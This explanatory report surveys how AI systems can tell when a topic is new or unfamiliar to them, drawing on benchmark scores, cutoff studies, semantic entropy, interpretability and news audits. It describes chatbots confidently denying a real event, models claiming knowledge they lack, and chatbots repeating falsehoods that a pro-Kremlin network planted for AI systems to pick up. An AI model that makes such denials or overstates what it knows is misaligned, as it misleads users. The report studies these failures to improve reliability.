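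Developers may have trained the later models on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in July, and The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors. Each hidden game would still be new to the model, but exploring a game without instructions would be a familiar kind of task after practice on hundreds of similar puzzles. The scores don't show whether the models improved through such practice or became better at handling unfamiliar tasks in general.

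### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

On the day of the 62.7% result, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness. The games were the same, but the two harnesses keep different amounts of the model's earlier work.

In the Standard harness, a model decides which notes to carry forward, and it loses its private reasoning between actions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

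| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures are the best result in each column, so they come from different settings. The difference is 36 points at maximum effort and larger with reasoning effort at "none", even though that setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better handling of the game's history.

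OpenAI had raised the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but the September results support its explanation. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair.

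Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports the two results separately. The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixes results from the two harnesses. The higher score better shows how Astra performs with the memory features OpenAI built for it.

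With those features, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### What helps on an unfamiliar task

Documentation helps most when it describes the exact task and the agent already has the skills to follow it. The language manuals in EsoLang-Bench did little for models that couldn't apply them. By contrast, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. The agent that wrote the manuals had already played those games, so they were more like walkthroughs than rule books. The result also covers only the 25 public games, and Bedi's company makes software for agents.

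Even a description of the solution can fail to help an agent. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the method behind the reference solution for each InnovatorBench task, its score for designing loss functions rose from 13.0 to 22.7, but its overall average fell from 24.0 to 13.9. They attribute the fall to coding errors. The agent abandoned simple methods it could implement and tried the better method but couldn't get it to work.

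Feedback from running the code is more consistently useful, but the amount matters. In the first EsoLang-Bench experiments, giving models up to five attempts with the interpreter's output raised the average score across models and languages from about 1.3% to only 2.3%. According to an early version of the EsoLang-Bench website, coding agents with interpreters did about twice as well as models given only prompts, reaching 13.8% in Brainfuck. The much higher scores in June came from agents that could build and test their own tools.

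The same approach works in games. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. In a separate test with a code sandbox, Astra built a route finder for a maze game, added programs to handle combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Each wrong prediction meant that a rule in its model of the game needed correcting. An agent can learn an undocumented procedure this way as long as its mistakes have visible consequences and it is allowed to make many.

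In one EsoLang-Bench set-up, adding comments from a second language model gave no better results than the interpreter's output alone. The second model read the failed program and the interpreter's output, then explained what to fix, which doubled the number of model calls. This is weak evidence because the models solved few problems either way. Sharma and Chopra suggest that a critic model without knowledge of the language adds mistakes of its own.

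### How much carries over to a written report

An agent writing a report lacks the rapid cycle of attempt, error and correction that helped with Seaborn and the maze game. If it writes that a factory opened in 2019 when it opened in 2021, no error message appears, and the agent can finish without noticing the mistake.

An agent can still test parts of a report by running simple checks, such as recalculating a percentage, confirming that a link opens, or searching the cited page for a quotation. These checks take little compute, and a failed one gives the agent a specific error to correct. But an agent can pass them and still be wrong, as with the visible tests in GitChameleon 2.0. If it learns only that a citation failed, it may look for another page that contains the same sentence instead of checking whether the sentence is true.

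A second model reviewing the draft has less evidence to work with than the critic in EsoLang-Bench, which had the interpreter's output. If both models lack the same recent fact, the reviewer may accept an error or replace a true statement with an outdated one.

The question about the phone battery from the first section is even harder to settle. Six websites repeat one buyer's complaint, so every link in a report about it would open and every quotation would match its source. Someone would have to charge several of the phones and measure their temperature, which a search agent cannot do.

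## Telling from the model that a topic is unfamiliar

A mistake in a report produces no error message, so a system needs to recognise an unfamiliar topic before it relies on memory. Some evidence that a topic is unfamiliar comes from the web, such as the number of independent pages about it. Other evidence comes from the model, and a system can collect it before searching. This evidence can show whether the topic is new to the model, but not whether little has been written about it.

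### A popularity threshold

Mallen, Asai and colleagues tested an early, simple novelty detector in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, to find out whether models know less about less popular subjects. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. They wrote a question template for each of 16 relationships, so an entry linking a film to its director became a question about who directed it. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

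Page views are a proxy for how often a subject appears in the training data. Counting appearances directly takes a lot of computation, and outsiders can't do it if the developer keeps the data private.

In closed-book tests of ten models, accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every relationship. GPT-3, the strongest model, correctly answered about 35% of all questions but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model with six billion parameters correctly answered 15% of those 4,000, so the extra size helped mainly with popular subjects.

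The researchers then used a search program called Contriever to add one Wikipedia paragraph to each question. The table shows how this changed GPT-3's answers, as shares of all questions.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it hurt. Retrieval had the clearest advantage on less popular subjects, while answering from memory worked as well or better on popular ones.

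Mallen and colleagues used this pattern to decide when to search. Their system looks up the subject's page views, searches if the number is below a threshold, and otherwise answers without searching. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions. Each relationship has its own threshold because popularity matters more for some facts than for others. For example, a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, but it can't guess who directed an obscure film.

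The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes a background passage from memory. The threshold also halved the cost of using GPT-3, because the model had fewer paragraphs to read. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters gained little, since they needed to search for almost every question. On EntityQuestions, a second question set mostly about obscure subjects, the saving was only 15%, with no loss of accuracy.

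*Retrieval Helps or Hurts* (Maekawa et al., 2024) later refined the measure by considering the popularity of the relationship as well as the subject. Larger models recalled popular facts well, and could recall common relationships even for less common subjects, but had trouble with rare combinations of subject and relationship. A model might therefore correctly name the country a small town is in, but not the person who designed its town hall. The researchers' system used both measures of popularity to choose between memory and retrieval.

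The popularity threshold for searching also has to change with the model. Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to remember facts that are somewhat less popular, but not many of the rarest ones. A threshold tuned on GPT-3 would probably make a stronger model search more often than it needs to. Today's agents usually search anyway, so popularity may be more useful for deciding how much evidence to require than for deciding whether to search.

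Page views are a poor measure of how familiar a model is with people and events that have just become famous. A footballer who scores the winning goal in a final may attract a million readers this week, although the model finished training before she became well known. Using only page views from before the training cutoff would fix this case, but it would not help with a new fact about someone who was already famous, such as a politician's resignation yesterday.

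### Frequency and prediction error

A developer who has the training data can count how often it mentions a subject instead of relying on page views. The count can be misleading because two people may share a name, and a hundred copies of one article contain no more information than the original.

Without the training data, researchers can measure how well a model predicts a text about the topic. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, it is

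perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and poorer predictions raise the number.

*Dated Data* uses perplexity to find out how recent a model's knowledge of a source is. The researchers collect versions of the same documents from different dates and measure the model's perplexity on each. The date of the version with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for that source. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

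Models trained only on old text are useful for testing whether prediction error reveals an unfamiliar topic, because their cutoffs are known. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several of them on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. As expected, their prediction error began to rise around the cutoff. However, a model may fail to recall an event it saw in training, so the researchers also asked the models about each event directly. Low perplexity can also mislead when a text uses stock phrases, since a model can predict the wording of a routine company announcement without knowing anything about the company.

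### The topic's date and the cutoff

Checking dates takes less work. The system finds the latest event that a question depends on and treats the topic as new if that event happened after the model's cutoff. This catches last week's news but misses older topics that the model knows little about, such as an obscure village. It also requires correct dates for both the event and the cutoff.

A topic's date may not be obvious from the question. The LiveBrowseComp question about an email marketing tool depended on a recent software flaw, even though its answer was 2020, and the question about lead in factory workers' blood mentioned no date.

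A model's knowledge cutoff is just as hard to establish. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, then used an algorithm to find the dates at which scores fell abruptly. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the developer's cutoff date for Llama 3.3.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Falls in score on news questions |
|---|---|---|
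| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 |

On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. A system that used only the developer's cutoff date would treat nearly two years of partly known events as familiar. Some of the drop reflects caution, because the model declined to answer 46.8% of questions about the middle period.

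Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier fall marks the end of Claude Sonnet 4's initial training data, with less text added for later dates. Their results give reason to doubt this, because Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also show a fall within a week of the same date in February 2023. Four developers are unlikely to have independently chosen that week as a cutoff. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used the same web crawl.

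The cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Qian and colleagues tested models on US figures for specific dates, such as monthly inflation and month-end share prices, and on interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on these after mid-2021. The same model's cutoff on the news questions was October 2023, more than two years later. The two groups defined the cutoff differently, but a plausible explanation is that an exact monthly figure has to appear in the training data more often than a headline for a model to learn it. A system that reports figures should therefore allow a wider margin before the official cutoff.

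### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so asking it the same question several times can produce different answers. If it has learned the fact, the answers should agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they differ, because comparing the wording would count "1743" and "In 1743" as different answers.

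For each pair of answers, a language model checks whether each one implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into the same group. The semantic entropy of a question x is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the system can't see the probabilities, it can use each group's share of the answers.

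Suppose a user asks when the church in the obscure village burned down, and the model gives five answers: "1743", "In 1743", "It burned down in 1743", "1768" and "1801". The groups have three, one and one answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms,

SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If all five answers gave the same year, the semantic entropy would be 0. If they gave five different years, it would be log 5, or about 1.61. Comparing only the wording would also give 1.61 in this example, because no two answers are worded identically.

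Five samples give only a rough measure. If the model answers 1743 60% of the time, all five samples will agree on 1743 in about 8% of cases (0.6⁵). More samples reduce this risk but require more computation. For a long report, the system also has to repeat the process for each factual claim it checks.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as naming a former office-holder or repeating a popular mistake, because all five answers agree and the entropy is 0. This is a serious weakness for new topics, where such errors are common. High entropy can also mislead when a request has many correct answers, such as naming any French city.

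The samples also have to come from a closed-book test. If an agent searches first and finds the same wrong page five times, its answers will agree because of the page, whether or not the model was familiar with the topic.

A model's answers can also change when the surrounding text changes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 21 models were asked whether true statements were correct, then asked again with 100 other statements placed before the question. In some tests, the added statements came from fiction the models had probably seen in training, such as a statement that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific. In others, they used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. The invented names generally made models withdraw more of their correct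 judgements than the familiar fiction did, often more than half.

The withdrawn statements often contained ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts, which suggests that models change their judgments more easily when the knowledge is less familiar. But the models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, and that answer may have fit the context better after 100 lines about places that don't exist. The result therefore only modestly supports using instability as a signal that a topic is unfamiliar.

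### Features that respond to known names

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it for signs that a topic is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and sorted the names by whether the models could state facts about them. In all four categories, some features were active mainly for known names and others mainly for unknown ones.

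These features also affected the answers. Strengthening a feature for known names could make a model invent facts about an unknown person, and strengthening one for unknown names could make it decline questions about a known person. A developer could detect novelty by reading these features before the model answers, without generating several samples.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some features push the model towards replying that it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features that suppress the default ones. The model could therefore name Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person.

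This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", although the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

A detector based on these features would have the same weakness as page views. If a famous politician resigned yesterday, their name would still look familiar. Users of commercial models usually can't read internal features either, so only the developer could offer this signal. The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

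### Asking the model what it knows

Asking a model whether it knows a topic needs no special access, but the answer is often wrong. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated financial facts. For example, they asked for US inflation in June 2023 and offered four values. In another version, they listed each value twice, once with a claim to know the answer and once with an admission of guessing.

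GPT-5 chose the correct value for 76% of the 1,340 scored facts, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. The scored set leaves out figures that could be answered correctly by repeating the previous month's value, so the two percentages cover slightly different sets of questions.

Some of the correct answers were guesses, since random guessing would get about 27% right. If GPT-5 had guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have needed to know about 67% of the scored facts to reach 76%. The real share is probably lower, because knowing related facts can improve a guess. For example, June's inflation figure is easier to guess if you know May's and July's. Even so, GPT-5 seems to have known considerably more than it claimed.

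GPT-5 answered correctly on 75% of the facts it said it didn't know from the period it knew well, but on only 33% of such facts from after that period. A system that searched whenever the model said it didn't know would therefore look up many facts the model could have recalled, which wastes time but does little harm. It is worse when a model claims to know something it doesn't. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know figures from as late as early 2023, although its accuracy fell to chance for figures from after mid-2021.

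The wording of a request can also change how often a model claims prior knowledge without changing what it can answer. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if the current date were before the outcome was known, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B was as unreliable as Grok-4 when asked for its knowledge cutoff, giving a date two years earlier than the point where its scores fell.

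Researchers sometimes use a model's answers about its own knowledge to choose test material. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted topics unfamiliar to GPT-4o-mini, which has an October 2023 cutoff. They gave it 20 topics linked to later developments and asked for the year, any specific facts and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The model placed eight topics after its cutoff, all with a confidence of 1, and reported reliable knowledge of the other twelve.

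Several of the eight plausibly came after the cutoff, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge. The eight also included Project 2025, a plan for reorganising the American government. The model was wrong to place it after the cutoff, because the Heritage Foundation started it in 2022, according to a list of true claims in the same study. The model may still have been right that it had little information about the project, which is mainly what a novelty detector has to detect.

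The other twelve topics include climate change and health fears about 5G phone masts, which people discussed long before October 2023. On these topics, the model could have plenty of information about the general subject but none about the latest development. A detector should therefore test the model on the specific event or claim.

Guo and colleagues did ask about specific claims in a second step, using 800 false claims about the eight topics. GPT-4o-mini said it had no reliable basis for judging 398 of them and relevant general knowledge for 370. These reports partly predicted how well the model separated true claims from false ones. On a seven-point scale, it rated true claims 0.28 points more believable than the false claims it said it had no basis for judging, and 1.27 points more believable than the false claims for which it reported general knowledge.

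That comparison probably overstates how well the model detects its own limits. Some false claims, such as one that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, were easy to reject without any knowledge of the event. The model could report a basis for rejecting such a claim and give it a low rating simply because the claim was absurd.

### Original ideas and unfamiliar topics

Researchers also use "novelty" to mean originality, or how much an idea differs from earlier ideas. A teacher's new quiz on familiar facts is original in this sense. The history of an obscure village may be well known to local historians and still be unfamiliar to the model. A system that confuses originality with unfamiliarity may relax its checks because an idea is unoriginal, even when the field is entirely unfamiliar to the model.

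Testing whether an idea is original requires a record of earlier work. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that retrieves the most similar ideas from a collection of papers and has a language model score the new idea against each one. A simple classifier then uses the scores to decide whether the idea is original. The decision depends heavily on the collection, because a missing paper can make an old idea look new.

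Language models are not reliable judges of originality either. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written assessments with reviewers' comments on 1,684 conference papers and found that the models had a limited understanding of what was new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable models' verdicts are by asking six models which of two research ideas was more novel. In each pair, one idea had been praised as original by conference reviewers, and the other, written by a person or a language model, was less original.

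Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One prompt told the model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. On pairs that included a generated idea, leaving out the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs.

The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the generated ideas were less original. A computer science professor checked 30 of these pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with the assumed order every time. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

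Giving the models five abstracts of related papers raised accuracy for only some of them, by at most 16 points. Sternlicht and colleagues also allowed GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited searches. It scored 0.78 out of 1, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five preselected abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

To see why retrieval helped so little, the researchers examined ten cases in which it had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the model found separate papers on two concepts and dismissed an original combination of them. In another, it had correctly described an idea as a combination of known parts, but reversed its verdict when the five retrieved abstracts contained no close match, even though so few abstracts can't show that an idea is new.

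## Telling from the sources that a topic is new

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, *Wired* magazine asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the search service Perplexity why the United States had done this. It used the free, default versions of the three chatbots, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also denied the capture and said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

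News organisations had already reported the raid, so a search would have found plenty of evidence. An agent that answers without searching also misses signs on the web that a topic is new, which a model's weights can't provide. Pages about the topic appear suddenly, many people start searching for it, and the early reports may contradict one another or all come from one witness.

### The decision to search

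The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, according to the centre's article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). The version that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in two days. The Tow Center therefore concluded that the training data was not the limiting factor. It thinks ChatGPT is inconsistent about when to search.

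The second test shows that ChatGPT could find the answer by searching, but it doesn't show why the first attempt failed. The decision to search may be partly random, so some users got a search on Saturday morning and others didn't. OpenAI may have changed something between the two tests. There was also much more coverage by Monday. Asking the question 50 times within the same hour and recording whether a search ran would have distinguished randomness from the other two explanations.

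In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offers a different explanation. He argues that language models are stuck at the time of their training and that companies keep correcting individual errors by hand. He takes it as a sign of such a correction that ChatGPT seemed to get the question right a couple of hours after Wired's test. This timing is weak evidence, because an automatic system that reacts to a surge in questions would produce the same improvement. His general point is still compatible with the Tow Center's, since the model's fixed weights contained no information about the raid and it did not search for any.

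Companies reveal little about how their products decide to search. CJR describes automated routing systems that use signals from the prompt and its context to decide when to run a live search, since each one takes computing power and delays the answer. OpenAI tells users in its marketing material only that ChatGPT will choose to search depending on what they ask. In one case, a Perplexity spokesman told Wired that the company had flagged the magazine's question as "likely fraud", so it spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data.

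A router has to determine from the question whether the model's training data is enough to answer it. That is easy when the user writes "today" or "latest". Wired's question was harder because it referred to a country and a president that are well covered in any model's training data, and only the event was new. The system can't check the event's date against the cutoff, as the previous section described, if it has no information about the event.

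One remedy is to require the system to search before it denies that something happened. This rule would have caught both failures on 3 January. It would also trigger searches for many questions that do contain a false claim, but those answers usually benefit from a source too.

Skipping the search makes chatbots much less accurate on recent news, as *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* shows. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC articles over 14 days in February 2026, then asked the US and Canadian questions with and without web search. Without search, scores fell by 31 points for GPT-5 and 46 points for Grok 4. Grok 4's wrong answers rose from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 questions a day.

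Even without search, the models chose the right option 51 to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Same-day stories often concern people and disputes a model already knows. This background helps it guess, but it can also make a new event look like a familiar topic.

### What system prompts say about later events

Developers can tell a model its cutoff in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. xAI and Anthropic publish theirs, and the news study compares the two. A Grok prompt from November 2025 contains the sentence "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." This may describe the whole product, which can search, but it isn't true of the model's weights. Claude's prompt gives the cutoff as the beginning of August 2025. The prompt also instructs Claude to tell users that it often can't know about later events, and to suggest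 turning on web search.

The researchers noticed that Claude's prompt gives a later cutoff than the January 2025 date they had found in Anthropic's documentation, and attributed the difference to a product convention. A simpler explanation is that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends later than its most reliable knowledge, as described earlier.

It is hard to tell how much these instructions matter. With search on, Grok 4 answered 95.0% of the questions in all six languages correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.4%, so the inaccurate sentence did no visible harm. The researchers note that the products also differ in their training data, search engines and tools, any of which could explain the gap. Claude's published prompt also doesn't cover every chat. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, some chats use the published version for current models when web search is off.

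A system prompt can also contain recent news. The one for Claude Opus 5 states that the US Department of Commerce lifted certain export controls on 30 June 2026 and that Anthropic restored access to the affected models the next day. It tells Claude that these events happened after its training data was collected, that it shouldn't deny them, and that it should check for newer information when it can search. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the passage is meant to prevent wrong answers about the controls.

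This is the kind of manual correction Marcus suspects, although it isn't evidence of what OpenAI did in January. It should work well for an event that a developer expects users to ask about. But nobody at these companies could have written a similar notice about Maduro before the raid, so a general solution has to detect new events automatically.

### Google's notice about changing results

Search engines faced this problem before chatbots did. In 2021, Google announced that it had trained its systems to detect when a topic is changing rapidly and "a range of sources hasn't yet weighed in". When both conditions hold, Google shows a notice above the results. The notice begins, "It looks like these results are changing quickly," and adds that reliable sources can take time to publish information about a new topic. Google's example was a search for a UFO filmed travelling at 106 miles per hour.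 Google introduced the notice first in English in the United States.

The second condition keeps the notice from appearing on every big story. Results about a general election change by the minute, but hundreds of newsrooms cover the election, so a reader has little reason to wait. The UFO video, by contrast, drew a lot of interest before anyone reliable had looked into it.

### Building a detector from bursts and sources

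Google's announcement doesn't explain how the detection works, but a simple version needs little more than counting. A burst is a sudden rise above the usual level. For a day with k searches on a topic, the size of the burst is

z = (k − μ) / σ

where μ is the average number of searches a day over the past few weeks, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies.

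Suppose people search for the phone maker's name together with "overheating" 40 times on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15. There are 52 searches on Saturday, when the buyer posts the complaint about the hot battery, and 400 on Sunday.

| Day | Searches | Calculation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 52 | (52 − 40) / 15 | 0.8 |
| Sunday | 400 | (400 − 40) / 15 | 24 |

A detector that reacts to any value above 4 would ignore Saturday and mark the topic as new on Sunday. A lower threshold would catch the story sooner but would also react to ordinary variation. Seasonal increases, such as the rise in searches for Christmas recipes every December, can also cause false alarms. Using the same week of the previous year as the baseline prevents most of them.

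The same calculation works for newly published pages, which an agent can count even without access to search logs. A burst of new pages shows only that people are publishing more, as with Sunday's seven pages about the battery, so the detector also has to count independent sources. It can follow each page's links and credits back to the earliest page, then group pages that share long passages, a photograph or the same quoted witness. All seven battery pages end up in one group, so they count as one independent source. The grouping fails when a site rewrites a story in its own words without giving credit, because the copy looks like a second source.

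The remaining signal is disagreement between sources. The semantic entropy formula from the previous section can measure it, with independent sources in place of repeated samples. Suppose four newsrooms report the number of people injured in a factory fire as 12, 12, 30 and 45. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of about 1.04. If all four give the same figure a week later, the entropy is 0 and the topic has probably settled. The measure only works after the grouping step, because copies of one report always agree.

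Sources can also disagree for reasons unrelated to novelty. In the news study, a Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English maritime reports with a different scope and date gave 10 to 12%. Models that found the English reports gave the wrong answer to a question about the Hindi article. Relying on a source about the same subject but with different details accounted for 32.7% of the 1,497 errors the researchers classified. Another 38.8% came from finding nothing relevant or too little. Misreading the correct source caused only 3.3%, so a warning based on what a search finds or fails to find addresses the most common problems.

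The number of sources a detector finds depends on the languages it searches. When models in that study answered questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local stories. A detector that counted only English pages would make a similar mistake by treating a story in every Hindi newspaper as thinly documented. Searching in several languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that an AI tool had found the only published rebuttal of one conspiracy theory, which was written in Turkish.

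### Data voids and the AI Overviews of May 2024

A burst detector can't help with a question that almost nobody has asked. In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results, available to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared screenshots of bad ones, including an answer to how many rocks a person should eat. Google explained that practically no one had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web page discussed it seriously, a situation it called a data void. However, a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview presented the joke as fact and linked to the company's website.

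Google designs AI Overviews to show only information that the top web results support. This safeguard can fail in a data void, where the top result may be the only one and may be wrong. Counting serious, independent sources therefore offers more protection than checking that a source exists.

Bursts and source counts detect different problems, as these four cases show:

| Topic | Burst | Independent sources | Suitable response |
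|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro's capture, on the morning of 3 January | yes | many | search before answering |
| The phone battery, on Sunday | yes | one | search, then warn that little is known |
| Eating rocks, before the screenshots | no | no serious ones | show no summary |
| An obscure village with good local histories | no | several | search, with no special warning |

Neither signal would flag the village, although the model has almost no information about it. Only the checks on the model described in the previous section would reveal that.

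People can also fill a data void on purpose. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots whether the Moldovan parliamentary leader Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated the invented story as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The story came from the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish large amounts of text for AI systems to pick up. A detector that counted websites would find many sources for such a story, but very few if it recognised the network and grouped the sites by origin.

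Across all topics in that test, the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases. They had declined to answer 31% of the time a year earlier, but never did in August 2025. The Decoder attributes the increase in false claims to web search, which replaced refusals with answers from unreliable pages. That is plausible for chatbots that had recently gained search, but it doesn't explain Perplexity's results. Perplexity was already a search service in 2024, when it debunked every false claim, yet it repeated 46.67% of false claims in 2025.

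### Does Google keep AI Overviews off the news?

After the errors of May 2024, Google announced more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some types of query where they had not been useful. It also said it already aimed not to show them for hard news topics, where freshness and accuracy matter. Withholding the overview is a strict response to novelty, since the system gives no answer and the user gets only links.

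Figures from 2026 suggest that Google follows this aim for breaking headlines but not for recent news in general. The search data company NewzDash measured how often overviews appeared in different categories, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) published the results in March:

| Category | Searches with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Health | 60.51% |
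| Technology | 38.23% |
| Business | 36.58% |
| World news | 16.86% |
| National news | 14.40% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 5.38% |

NewzDash published the figures without explaining how it chose the searches, and the data can't support the precision of the decimals. Even so, the large gap between health and breaking news is hard to explain unless Google treats the two differently.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard asked 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and an AI Overview appeared for 27 of them. The stories concerned current events such as the shelling of a monastery in Kyiv.

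The two results probably differ because the searches were different. The false stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so some were months old, and Google doesn't define "hard news". Google also told NPR that such queries are rare and don't represent normal use. But data voids are most likely for rare questions about recent, disputed events. Based on these figures, Google withholds summaries most reliably on major headlines, which have the best coverage.

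### What the 2026 audits show about recent topics

In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines the same 30 questions. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview corrected the false premise. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories.

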